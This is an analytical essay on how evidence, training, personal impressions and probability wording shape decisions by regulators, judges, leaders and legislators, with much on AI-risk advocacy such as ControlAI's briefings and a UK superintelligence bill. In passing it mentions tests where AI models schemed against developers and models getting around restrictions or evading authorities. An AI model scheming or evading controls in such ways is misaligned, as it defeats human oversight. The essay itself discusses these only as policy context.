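Hamilton and Viscusi (1999), in *How costly is “clean”?*, found that at most of the 150 sites they studied, the EPA could expect to prevent fewer than 0.1 cases, at a cost of more than $100 million per case. A clean-up reaches $100 million per case if, for instance, it costs $10 million and prevents an expected 0.1 cases.

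In a related study of 130 sites, *Are Risk Regulators Rational?*, Viscusi and Hamilton (1999) found that the level of risk regulators aimed for depended largely on politics and biased judgements of risk. Regulators showed signs of anchoring (staying too close to an initial number) and the availability heuristic (judging a danger by how easily examples come to mind). They also treated risks to people who might one day live at a site like risks to people who already lived there. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Superfund Waste*, only 14 of the 150 sites in the first study had residents.

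However, regulators were not entirely free to choose. In 1986 Congress told the EPA to prefer permanent clean-ups to containing the waste, because it suspected the Reagan administration of favouring polluters. Officials who chose an expensive clean-up to comply with the law were not using a shortcut. An earlier article, *The Benefits and Costs of Regulatory Reforms for Superfund* (Hamilton and Viscusi, 1997), blamed both the law and the way regulators applied it. The cost per cancer case also leaves out any other benefits of a clean-up, such as preventing other illnesses.

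Gupta, Van Houtven and Cropper also found evidence that the EPA weighed costs when they analysed its decisions at more than 100 sites. The agency preferred burning contaminated soil to sealing it in place, but at larger sites it seemed willing to pay only up to $40 million extra to do so. So regulators could make sensible trade-offs between two methods while spending far too much for the number of cancers they prevented.

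Anchoring could matter a lot for AI, because regulators have few good numbers to start from. California's vetoed bill and the law that replaced it both covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Legislators may have had good reasons to keep that figure, such as making the rules predictable for companies. But a threshold chosen early can stay in place after the evidence for it is out of date, so advocates should ask for a deadline for regulators to review it.

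### Two weeks of economics for judges

Because judges decide whether an agency's reasons are good enough, a change in how they think can affect many rules. In *Ideas Have Consequences*, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024) studied whether a course could change their thinking. From 1976 to 1998 the Law and Economics Center, a US academic institute, ran two-week economics courses for federal judges. Businesses and conservative foundations paid for much of this. The judges stayed free at a beachside hotel, and their teachers included the free-market economist Milton Friedman and the more liberal Paul Samuelson. By 1990 about 40% of federal judges had attended.

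The researchers looked at how each judge's decisions changed after the course, compared with those of colleagues on the same court who attended in other years. Comparing attendees with judges who never went would have been misleading, because the two groups were different. Courts assign cases largely at random, so the judges should have had similar cases. For many years the course was full and the organisers gave places to whoever applied first, so judges could not fully control when they went.

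After attending the economists' course, appeal judges used more economic language in their written opinions and were about 16 to 17 percentage points more likely to vote against labour and environmental agencies. Trial judges became about 6 percentage points more likely to impose a prison term when sentencing. The economists had taught that heavier penalties deter crime, though this was not a major part of the course.

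Prison sentences increased by 8 points for crimes that did not involve drugs. For drug crimes, the increase was 4 points and not statistically significant. Friedman wanted to legalise drugs and usually began his lectures with the subject. If the judges had simply become tougher after meeting conservative lecturers, we would expect a similar increase for both kinds of crime. The difference suggests that the content of the teaching mattered, which the experiment with Brazilian mayors could not show.

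The result for agencies is less certain than its size suggests. In several versions of the analysis, judges' votes had begun to change before they took the course, so some may have attended because their views were already shifting. This pattern disappeared under other reasonable adjustments, but the researchers could not rule out that explanation. The result also depended on giving each judge's year equal weight, regardless of how many cases it contained. The judges' increased use of economic language faded in the long run.

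Some of the change may have come from new friends and cues from respected economists rather than from the course's arguments. Judges spent two weeks with the lecturers, and the organisers kept in touch with them afterwards. Republican-appointed judges who attended were more likely to join the Federalist Society, a conservative legal network.

It is even harder to tell whether the judges became better at their jobs. Ash and colleagues cite a study that found that trained judges' antitrust decisions were appealed less often. But other judges did not cite the trained judges' opinions more often, and those opinions did not contain more statistical language. The trained judges seem to have learned to think in terms of costs and incentives without becoming better at checking numbers. One regular lecturer said that the organisers let liberal economists teach only subjects where they posed little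 danger. So sustained teaching can probably change official decisions, even when it presents a one-sided case.

Judges are unusual officials because they have jobs for life and no boss who can overrule their opinions about economics. But Ash and colleagues also cite a study in which utility regulators set prices more in line with standard finance theory after a training programme. A course on AI for agency staff might therefore achieve more than another short report. If AI-risk groups paid for it, they would need to let sceptics teach the sessions on how likely a catastrophe is.

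### What changed in the EU's AI code?

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, and a voluntary code of practice describes how to comply. Independent experts wrote the code in several drafts. The European Commission published the second on 19 December 2024 and the third in March 2025. The third draft contained two commitments for all providers and 16 more for providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm.

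The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group that took part in the drafting, complained that the third draft greatly reduced transparency by requiring companies to disclose only "contact details". WITNESS, a human rights group, also criticised the changes to transparency in *EU AI Act* (2025), as did Hugging Face in its own *EU AI Act* (2025). Hugging Face is a company, so the opponents weren't all campaigners.

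Another change required companies to keep a form describing each model for ten years after they withdraw it. The consumer organisation BEUC welcomed this, but in its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act’s Code of Practice* it still objected to the draft's treatment of transparency and its list of systemic risks.

The public record does not show who asked for either change or which reasons persuaded the drafters. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) says that the drafters thoroughly reviewed stakeholders' feedback and made substantial changes because of it, but does not say whose feedback led to which change. This is much easier to trace in an EPA response document, which usually gives the number of the comment that staff are answering.

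The reduction in transparency may have been a concession to AI companies. The European Commission had planned workshops with them and with EU governments for late January 2025, between the two drafts. BEUC mentions a workshop for civil society groups on 24 March, after the third draft came out. The code is also voluntary, so the drafters had to write something companies would sign. When the code was finished, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen called it "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

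But the drafters may also have had a good legal reason, since a code that explains how to comply with a law can't add whatever duties its authors would like. BEUC accepted that the Act limited the code, though it thought the Act left room for stronger protection. Civil society groups also belonged to the working groups, so the drafters didn't hear only from companies. The timing of the workshops is consistent with companies having had more influence, but doesn't prove it.

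The code also contains ideas that people worried about extreme risk have long supported. techUK (2025), a technology trade association, says the third draft called on companies to let independent experts evaluate models with systemic risk. According to IAPP, the final version covers estimates of when a model might exceed the highest risk tiers. An outside expert could challenge such an estimate as an engineer challenges a pollution limit, if the company or the regulator lets the expert see it.

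## What moves heads of government and heads of companies?

Unlike US regulators, a president judging a foreign rival or a company head deciding when to release an AI model doesn't have to publish reasons or answer critics, so their personal habits of judgement matter a great deal. Researchers can't randomly assign briefings to presidents, so they have searched archives for evidence of what leaders relied on and run experiments on the kind of people who advise leaders.

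### Judging a rival by meeting him

Leaders often have to assess a danger that nobody can observe directly, such as whether another country plans a war. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), by the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo, examines how British leaders and intelligence services assessed Nazi Germany's intentions in the 1930s, and how their American counterparts assessed the Soviet Union's during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term. She reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials.

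Some theorists expect observers to judge a country by its weapons. Others expect them to look for actions that require a sacrifice, such as pulling troops out of a war, because a hostile country can make friendly speeches as easily as a peaceful one. Yarhi-Milo found that leaders also gave a lot of weight to vivid information, which is personal, concrete and emotionally involving, even when it required no sacrifice from the other side. Intelligence services relied mostly on military strength, which they were best at measuring.

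Until mid-1987 Reagan thought the Soviet Union wanted to expand. He met its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, at four summits between 1985 and 1988, and repeatedly cited his good impression of Gorbachev as a reason to believe Soviet aims had changed. The US defence establishment, meanwhile, estimated that Soviet military power was still growing.

Gorbachev had also made major concessions. He agreed to give up more medium-range missiles than the United States did, and in spring 1988 Soviet troops began to leave Afghanistan. Those concessions alone could have changed the mind of a president who had never met him, so it is hard to tell how much the friendship added. But Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, knew about the same concessions and still thought the Soviets wanted to expand.

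Neville Chamberlain's mistake about Hitler shows how risky it can be to rely on personal impressions. In September 1938 the British prime minister said he was satisfied that Hitler would keep his word to him, although some of his ministers thought Hitler's record of broken promises was better evidence than Chamberlain's impression. Chamberlain stayed optimistic until Germany invaded Czechoslovakia the following March. He then wrote to his sister that it was impossible to deal with Hitler after Hitler had broken all his assurances.

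The people who counted weapons also made serious mistakes. In April 1938 Britain's military chiefs estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942, more than two years after the war began. American analysts sometimes reasoned in a circle, using assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate Soviet forces and then using those estimates to infer Soviet intentions.

A leader's confidence can also discourage experts from disagreeing. Stansfield Turner, who ran US intelligence under Carter, later said he had to accept that Carter might understand the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev better than he did, because Carter had met Brezhnev and he had not.

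Yarhi-Milo's evidence has some weaknesses. Part of it comes from leaders' memoirs, and a former president may want to see himself as a good judge of character. In Britain the Foreign Office was responsible for political intelligence, so the military chiefs' focus on weapons may just reflect their job. All three cases also involve Western democracies judging dictatorships.

A head of government assessing AI risk could easily do what these leaders did, because an hour with the head of an AI company leaves a stronger impression than a table of test results, which is about as vivid as a count of missiles. Chamberlain at least met the man who would decide whether to go to war, but an AI executive can be completely sincere about safety and still be wrong about whether the next model will stay under control. Watching a model get around its restrictions would be vivid and more relevant than such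 a meeting, though it would still be only one case.

### What does "a fair chance" mean?

Leaders can also misunderstand advice that they read carefully. In 1961, US military planners privately agreed that a planned invasion of Cuba by exiles at the Bay of Pigs had about a 30% chance of success. According to *The Value of Precision* by Friedman, Baker and colleagues, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy in writing only that the plan had "a fair chance". The general who wrote the report expected people to take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant that the odds were favourable.

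Many officials still prefer to express probabilities in words rather than numbers. They worry that a percentage makes a guess look scientific and could encourage a leader to take a risk on weak evidence. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this with 407 people at two US military colleges. Most were American officers around the rank of lieutenant colonel or colonel, and the others were civilian officials and foreign officers.

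In one scenario, ISIS is holding three American aid workers and special forces have rehearsed a rescue. Some participants read that the hostages were "likely" to be at a certain compound and that, if they were, the soldiers were "very likely" to get them out alive. Others read that the chances were 65% and 80%. Both groups read that the estimates were subjective and the information was incomplete.

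Multiplying the two numbers gives the chance that the rescue succeeds:

chance of success = 0.65 × 0.80 = 52%

The two encouraging phrases therefore described a plan with roughly even odds of success. The experiment doesn't show how many participants worked this out, but only those who saw the numbers could do so easily.

The table shows how support for the proposed action changed, on a seven-point scale, when numbers replaced words.

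| Participants | What they judged | Change in support | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 199 officials at the first college | This rescue | −0.81 | < 0.001 |
| 208 officials at the second college | This rescue | −0.92 | 0.03 |
| The same 208 officials | All rescue, drone strike and military aid scenarios | −0.10 | 0.49 |
| 1,458 people recruited online | All rescue, drone strike and military aid scenarios | −0.45 | < 0.001 |

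The numbers clearly made officials more cautious about this rescue, not keener to act, which had been the main worry. Officials at the first college were also more willing to wait for further information when given numbers (4.1 points) than when given words (3.1). But there was almost no change across all the scenarios, so the results for officials don't show that numbers have this effect in general.

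Friedman and colleagues don't know why the numbers had this effect. Participants may have weighed the risks more carefully, or they may have disliked basing a decision on a number. Confusion is less likely, since people who saw numbers were, if anything, slightly more confident in their decisions.

In the experiment, the cautious choice was not to send soldiers into danger. With AI, it is less obvious which choice is cautious. A president who has to approve the release of a powerful model might hesitate after hearing that it has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. But a president considering a costly new law might doubt the law after hearing that it has a 30% chance of preventing a disaster. Advocates therefore can't assume that citing probabilities will always help their side.

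Advocates still have good reason to say how well they think a policy would work. In 2009 General Stanley McChrystal recommended sending 40,000 more soldiers to Afghanistan because this offered "the best prospect for success". He did not say how good that prospect was, and the best of several poor options may not be worth choosing. An advocate who calls outside testing the best protection against an AI catastrophe likewise doesn't say how much protection it would give.

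### Can officials estimate the odds themselves?

Friedman and colleagues also asked officials to estimate probabilities themselves. The 208 officials at the second college answered 35 questions, such as how likely it was that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some gave percentages and others chose from seven phrases, ranging from "remote" to "almost certain". The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score:

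score = (estimate − outcome)²

The score is the squared difference between the probability someone gives a statement and the outcome, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A lower score is better, and being confident and wrong raises it sharply. Someone who gives a statement a 90% chance scores 0.01 if it is true and 0.81 if it is false.

Officials who used percentages scored 14% worse on average than those who used phrases, mostly because they chose more extreme estimates. Other scoring methods gave gaps of 6% to 17%. The gap was not significant among the more accurate half of officials, so the problem may be mainly a lack of skill or effort, which training could help correct.

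Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, studied 1,894 national security officials and found that overconfidence was common. Two minutes of training significantly reduced it. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the improvement lasts once officials are back at work and under pressure to sound sure.

Forecasts of an AI catastrophe are much harder to score. Nobody will ever be able to usefully score an expert's forecast of a 10% chance of human extinction this century, so a president who hears 10% from one adviser and 0.1% from another can't check which has been more accurate in the past. Advisers could help by also forecasting events that can be checked within a year, such as whether a new model will pass a particular test of hacking skill. A poor record on those questions would be a reason to trust an adviser less, though a good one would not prove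 that the adviser is right about extinction.

### The president who watched *WarGames*

Reagan is one of the best-known examples of a president influenced by a story. *Dark Territory*, the journalist Fred Kaplan's history of cyber warfare, describes how Reagan watched *WarGames* on 4 June 1983. In the film, a teenager breaks into a US military computer and nearly starts a nuclear war.

Four days later, at a White House meeting about missiles and arms control, Reagan put down his notes, told everyone the plot, and asked General John Vessey, the country's most senior military officer, whether it could really happen. A week later Vessey told him that the problem was "much worse than you think". In September 1984 Reagan signed a directive on the security of government computers and communications. According to Kaplan, it was the first White House directive to deal with what people now call cyber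 warfare.

Vessey could answer quickly because others had been studying the problem for years. In 1967 the computer scientist Willis Ware had warned that someone who broke into one part of a shared network could move through the rest. Under President Carter, the Pentagon had ordered the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to set up a Computer Security Center. Vessey's staff passed Reagan's question to Donald Latham, a senior Pentagon official who had worked at the NSA and already knew the answer.

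Latham also took charge of drafting the directive. An apparent early version, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), is dated 1 September 1983 in a CIA archive. If that date is right, officials had a draft less than three months after Reagan saw the film. The signed version, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), begins with the rapid growth of computing and communications and the security problems that came with it.

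The film therefore probably affected when the government acted more than what it decided. Officials were also finding evidence of Soviet spying on American communications, so they might have produced a similar directive a few years later without the film. Members of Congress had been working on the subject too. In *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), Congress's auditors at the GAO testified that the directive broadly followed a House subcommittee's recommendations for protecting sensitive information.

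The film also drew on expert advice. While writing it, the screenwriters asked Ware whether their plot was plausible. He told them that the military computer was supposed to be closed to outsiders, but that some officers left a connection open so they could work from home at weekends. Ware's warning therefore reached the president partly through a film he had helped make more accurate.

Another briefing shows that presidents can take different things from the same facts. Carter learned about US methods for breaking into Soviet military communications and seemed fascinated by the technology. When Reagan heard the briefing a year later, he showed little interest in the details but was gripped by the conclusion that the United States could win a war. An adviser who prepares only the technical case, or only the dramatic one, may fail to interest the next president.

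Reagan's interest did not settle who would control computer security. Latham's draft put the NSA in charge and created a committee that Latham would lead. The law did not allow the NSA to spy on Americans, and Congress passed a bill by Representative Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, that denied the agency the new power. High-level politicians then largely forgot the issue for about a dozen years. When hackers broke into government systems under President Clinton, senior officials were shocked to learn how vulnerable the country was.

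AI-risk advocates can't count on a president seeing the right film, but they can brief the officials who would have to answer the president's questions afterward. The policies those officials have ready shouldn't give one agency so much power that Congress later takes that power away.

### When the person in charge is building the system

In 1967 the Pentagon was about to launch ARPANET, the network that had worried Ware and that later led to the internet. The programme's supervisor showed Ware's paper to its chief scientist, Lawrence Roberts, who was annoyed by it and begged the supervisor not to add a security requirement. Roberts said that would be like telling the Wright brothers that their first aeroplane had to carry twenty passengers for fifty miles. He also thought that the Soviet Union would need decades to build anything similar.

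Kaplan thinks Roberts was right about the Soviet Union, so Roberts had a reasonable argument for waiting. But by the time other countries caught up, large networks had spread around the world with no provision for security. Roberts had proposed going step by step, but nobody seems to have decided at which step security would become necessary.

Profit doesn't explain his decision, because he was working on a government research project with no customers or shareholders. He wanted the network to work, and Ware's advice would have made that harder. The head of an AI company could similarly respond to a warning about future models by pointing out that the current one isn't dangerous yet. Advocates might get further by asking the company what result would make it stop, and getting the answer in writing before anyone sees that result.

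The NSA had a different reason to leave security flaws alone, one that applied even if its managers accepted Ware's argument. They were reluctant to fix weaknesses in widely used equipment because the agency was spying on foreign governments that used it.

Company heads face a similar conflict. Suppose that delaying a model for three months would cost a company $1 billion and reduce the chance of a major accident by one percentage point. Suppose also that an accident would cost the company $20 billion and society as a whole $500 billion.

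expected benefit to the company = 0.01 × $20 billion = $200 million

expected benefit to everyone = 0.01 × $500 billion = $5 billion

In this invented example, the benefit to society is five times the cost of the delay, but the benefit to the company is only a fifth of that cost. A company head who accepts every step of the safety argument may therefore still release the model, especially if a competitor is about to release a similar one. A better argument about the risk wouldn't change this, but a rule that delayed every company might, because much of the $1 billion cost could be business lost to rivals.

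### Why did AI company heads act in 2026?

Two checks that Yarhi-Milo used would help outsiders work out why a company head chose caution. She looked at whether leaders changed their minds when the supposed cause appeared, and whether they mentioned it in their discussions at the time. With AI companies, outsiders can often check the timing, but they rarely see the private discussions.

Anthropic's limited release of Mythos looks like a response to evidence about the model's hacking ability. The company gave up sales to other customers, so the decision cost it more than a public statement would have. But a company could also limit a release to avoid lawsuits or because it lacked the computing power to serve everyone, and Anthropic could have had all three motives at once.

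The company heads who called in September for slower AI development did so after two months of disclosures about AI agents, and those incidents may have alarmed them. Warnings from their own staff, such as Jacob Coxon's, may also have played a part. Or companies already in the lead may have expected to benefit if everyone slowed down. A company gives up little by calling for a slower pace unless it also slows its own work, although these calls did cost investors money when AI shares fell.

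Staff seem to have had a more direct influence on Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who dropped his second donation to Leading the Future after employees objected. But the group had also campaigned against Alex Bores, only for another supporter of AI safety to win, so Brockman may have decided that giving more would be a poor use of money. Staff might also find it much harder to stop the release of a model than a political donation.

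Arguments made years earlier could still have contributed to all of these decisions. An engineer who has already thought about how a model might escape its restrictions is more likely to recognise the first signs and know what to recommend. Advocates who can't get a meeting with a company head may therefore do well to talk to the engineers that person would ask for advice, as Vessey's staff asked Latham.

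## What happens when advocates put extreme AI risk to lawmakers?

Legislators are easier to meet than company heads, and a few advocates have published accounts of warning them about human extinction. These accounts are much weaker evidence than an experiment, but they concern extreme AI risk rather than schools, tax letters or veterans' bills.

### Briefing UK politicians

ControlAI is a non-profit that wants governments to ban superintelligence, by which it means AI that is powerful enough to outcompete humanity and that no human can control. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes her meetings for the group between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third of the politicians she met were MPs, and a similar share sat in the House of Lords. The rest belonged to the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

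Most of the politicians knew little about AI. She estimates that 80–85% were only somewhat familiar with it, mainly from occasionally using a chatbot for simple tasks. An MP typically has three to five staff, many of whom spend their time on constituents' problems, and some members of the Lords have none. More politicians than she expected accepted a 45-minute briefing from a stranger who emailed them, and many welcomed the chance to ask basic questions.

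García Martínez advises against opening with the claim that AI could cause extinction, because the listener will ask how, and she says she lacks the authority to answer convincingly on her own. She starts instead with a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and shows the politician that its signatories include Nobel Prize winners and the heads of leading AI companies. She uses these names as a cue to get the politician to listen to the argument, and then explains what worries the signatories.

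One of her arguments is that AI is comparable to other high-risk industries, which have to meet strict safety standards, so AI should too. For example, engineers must show that a bridge can hold several times its maximum expected load. A critic could reply that engineers know how to test a bridge, while experts still disagree about how to show that a very capable AI system will stay under control. If no company could prove its system safe, a rule requiring that proof would amount to a ban.

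She also avoids jargon and looks for phrases that politicians can repeat, because any who support the campaign will have to explain why. One phrase is "grown, not built", meaning that developers train an AI system on data instead of writing its abilities line by line, and don't fully understand the result. She brings press articles and cites a YouGov poll, run with ControlAI, in which 87% of UK respondents wanted developers to prove their systems are safe before release.

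ControlAI asked every politician it met to publicly support a statement that acknowledged the extinction risk and called for regulation of the most advanced AI. One in three did, although people had told the group that no politician would accept such strong wording.

### What the endorsements are worth

García Martínez points out that politicians are usually too polite to call a meeting a waste of time, so a public endorsement is better evidence than a compliment. The meetings probably caused many of the endorsements, since few politicians would have joined the campaign without hearing from it. But each meeting combined an argument, famous names, a poll and a personal request. Nobody varied these separately, so we can't tell how many politicians would have signed after seeing only the names.

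The politicians had also agreed to meet ControlAI. Suppose it had emailed 700 people, 70 had agreed to meet and 23 of those had signed. A third of the people it met would have supported the campaign, but only about 3% of those it contacted. The figures of 700 and 23 are invented. Signing is also much less politically risky than voting against one's party. The account comes from someone who worked on the campaign.

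Later figures are higher. Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, reports that by March 2026 the group had briefed 279 lawmakers in several countries and that about half of those briefed in the UK went on to support it. The pitch may have improved, or AI may have been more in the news. Each new supporter also gave the next politician another example to follow. By then, more than 110 UK lawmakers had joined, still well under a tenth of the members of Parliament and the devolved legislatures.

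ControlAI's *2025 Impact report* says the group's work led to two debates in the House of Lords and a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. Witnesses in Canada included ControlAI staff and people from other organisations that warn about extinction. They could explain their reasoning to legislators at length, which isn't necessary when someone just signs a statement.

At least one UK legislator, Lord Hunt, has made the case in his own words. *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* relies heavily on authorities, including the head of the security service MI5 and the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. But Lord Hunt also argues, without appealing to authority, that a country that wins an AI arms race could lose control of its own military systems, so even the countries in the lead have an interest in an agreement. He mentions ControlAI, but that doesn't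 show whether the group persuaded him.

### From a briefing to a bill

In September 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would ban any AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can evade or disable the authorities. Officials would have to recognise such a system before anyone finished building it, so the bill would also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors", the resources developers could use to create one. The scope of these powers would depend heavily on what counts as a precursor.

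More than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it, but the government said the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Bills from individual MPs rarely become law without the government's help. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* said this one was unlikely to get much further than its second reading, scheduled for 13 November.

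ControlAI had built its coalition well before the AI incidents of July 2026. By March, a supporter had proposed a cybersecurity bill amendment that described superintelligent AI as a threat to national security. This fits Kingdon's advice to prepare a proposal before a policy window opens. The incidents may have drawn more attention to the bill, but they were not enough to persuade the government.

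Burnham did become more alarmed. On 30 November he told a committee of MPs that AI was at a tipping point, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He cited the government's AI Security Institute, which believed, but was not certain, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Like the legislators in the staffer experiments, he may have trusted an official adviser more than a campaigner. But a prime minister has good reason to cite his own experts in public, even if someone else persuaded him first.

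Burnham proposed that the G20 countries sign a "Manchester compact" on human control of AI in November 2027. He has not said that it would ban superintelligence. ControlAI has helped to put a ban before Parliament but has not obtained one.

ControlAI is now trying the same approach in the United States. It says that since mid-2025 it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff and asked them to support a global ban. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in both countries. The American bill comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who also want to pause AI development more generally until the country has safety rules.

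### Congressional staff in 2023

An earlier account, *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, describes 50 to 70 meetings in May and June 2023, when few people in Congress had settled views on AI. Its author, who uses the pseudonym Orpheus, was then working on projects at the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit that published the extinction statement ControlAI later used.

As in the UK, many people agreed to meet after an unsolicited email and wanted to learn the basics. Many found extinction plausible and some were already worried, though Orpheus had expected them to dismiss the idea as science fiction. Few planned to do anything about the risk. They had perhaps a hundred other priorities and were glad somebody else was working on it.

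About 10% of the offices were considering introducing AI legislation or helping with another office's bill. Many staff asked for a draft bill, which Orpheus didn't have. The regulatory proposals were in a paper of more than 20 pages, and Orpheus later wished it had been much shorter. Only about four staff members both cared a lot about extinction and were in a position to help pass a law. Orpheus thought finding these allies probably accounted for most of the trip's value.

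The two accounts suggest that legislators and their staff will listen to a warning about extinction and many will take it seriously. But Orpheus was a campaigner judging how well the meetings went, and the people there were polite, so they may have seemed more persuaded than they were. The openness of 2023 also didn't last everywhere, and members of Congress had become more sceptical by 2024.

### Should advocates lead with extinction?

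Orpheus mentioned loss of control in the meetings, but usually as one of several dangers and rarely as the main one. In hindsight, Orpheus would have emphasised it more. Advocates still disagree about how much to emphasise it, and both sides have good reasons.

García Martínez argues that advocates who think humanity could die out should say so, because politicians deserve to hear what advocates really believe. There is also a practical reason to be open, since a legislator who hears mostly about chatbots and fraud will write a law about those. If the legislator later learns that the advocate was worried about extinction all along, they may stop trusting the advocate.

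A modest request could also fail to address the danger. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, Miotti rejects the call by heads of AI companies for a slower pace, arguing that it would still end in superintelligence. This is a strong argument if nobody can learn to control such a system in the extra time, but slowing down would reduce the risk if researchers could use that time to make it safe.

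The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a long-established organisation that warns about AI, is similarly direct. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared a MIRI text with one by an investor who wants faster AI development and one by an institute concerned with present harms. In its text, MIRI warns that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity and calls for a way to switch AI development off. Oldenburg and Papyshev think all three treat the future as largely fixed and so narrow the choices that governments consider. That seems partly unfair to MIRI, which wouldn't ask for an off switch if it thought governments couldn't change course.

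Advocates who lead with nearer harms can point to things that have already happened, such as what an AI agent did to Hugging Face. Legislators can check those events, unlike a forecast about a system that doesn't exist. A specific harm also makes a law easier to write, because staff can ask which rule would have prevented it. No committee or agency is responsible for preventing human extinction, but some already deal with hacking and fraud.

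Forecasts can also damage an advocate's credibility. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, said that people building superintelligence believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If 2030 passes without a disaster, opponents will quote him. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. A 10% forecast leaves a 90% chance of no such catastrophe, so survival wouldn't prove the estimate wrong, but many voters would probably remember it as a false alarm.

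Some critics object that talk of extinction distracts from current harms. It could, because a committee has limited time. But worries about AI don't always compete for that time. Members of the House roundtable in April 2026 raised extinction and several more immediate harms together, and the same independent evaluators could look for several kinds of danger.

The two approaches are more alike than they seem. García Martínez is direct about extinction, but she begins by naming other people and uses present-day examples, such as tests in which AI models schemed against their developers. Orpheus put loss of control in a list but didn't hide it. Advocates can start with a recent incident, say plainly that they fear something much worse, and explain how one might lead to the other.

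ControlAI could test a warning about extinction, which the AI email experiment didn't do, by choosing at random whether each meeting opens with the extinction statement or a recent incident. A month later, an interviewer who didn't know which opening each politician had heard could ask the politician to explain the risk. The results would show whether politicians remembered the reasons, as well as whether they signed.

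### Where the reasoning divides

The best opening may also depend on why people disagree about the risk. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast, an interview programme that often covers technology. They used several AI models to break what the guests said into conclusions and premises, including unstated premises. They then used the models to compare optimists with pessimists and look for where their reasoning first became incompatible.

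The comparison covered 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. The table shows how often each kind of premise appeared in the arguments and how often it was the root of a disagreement. Definitions made up the small remainder.

| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | 10.7% | 25.7% |
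| Current fact | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The guests therefore disagreed mostly about what AI will do and how, and much less about present facts or values. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, thinks the risk is overstated, while Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently, but both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for defences to keep up. Yampolskiy replies that a defence that usually works isn't good enough, because humanity might not recover from the first failure.

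The politicians García Martínez met raised objections of the same kind. One said that a company's board would stop a dangerous project, which is a claim about cause and effect. A staff member thought ChatGPT was only good for mediocre chicken recipes, so stronger claims about AI presumably sounded far-fetched. An advocate would have to explain why a board might fail, or show what newer systems can do, because a list of famous signatories doesn't answer either objection.

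The study's findings may not apply to legislators, who have budgets and voters to think about, because podcast guests are mostly experts or people close to the field. Two human reviewers found few problems in 200 of the extracted arguments, but they did not check the later sorting of disagreements. People may also choose a forecast that suits their values, which would be hard to detect from their words. Koçak and colleagues do cite a separate project in which opposing experts talked for months and reached a similar diagnosis, but very little agreement.

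The result is somewhat encouraging for advocates. Researchers can test claims about cause and effect, and events will show whether a forecast was right, but a dispute about values may never end. Koçak and colleagues warn that this could change if people's views on AI become part of their political identity.

### How AI becomes a party issue

Jacobson and colleagues surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied four AI laws that Idaho, Illinois and Colorado passed between 2019 and 2022. They identified four triggers that can divide the parties, and the table gives an example of each from those laws.

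| Trigger | The parties mostly agreed | The parties divided |
|---|---|---|
| How legislators define the problem | Secret software helps decide who stays in jail before trial (Idaho, 2019) | Insurance software discriminates by race (Colorado, 2021) |
| What the law requires | Employers tell applicants that AI will assess their video interviews, and get consent (Illinois, 2019) | Employers report applicants' race to the state (Illinois, 2021) |
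| Who takes part | Six academics support limits on facial recognition (Colorado, 2022) | Insurers oppose civil rights and consumer groups (Colorado, 2021) |
| Which area of policy it belongs to | Schools and policing together (Colorado, 2022) | Insurance and consumer protection (Colorado, 2021) |

The Idaho law shows how a sponsor can avoid a trigger. The bill originally required proof that the software was free from bias. Opponents replied that the existing bail system was unfair and that bias in the software was only a theoretical problem. The sponsor, a Republican, dropped the requirement but kept a rule that let the public inspect how the software worked. The legislature then passed the bill unanimously.

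Good framing may not explain the agreement on this bill. The bail insurers' trade association helped draft it because software that let more people go home before trial threatened its members' business. The sponsor also won agreement by removing the part that dealt with bias. Jacobson and colleagues call such agreement a "pseudo-consensus", because each party may support a light rule for its own reasons but object to a stronger one.

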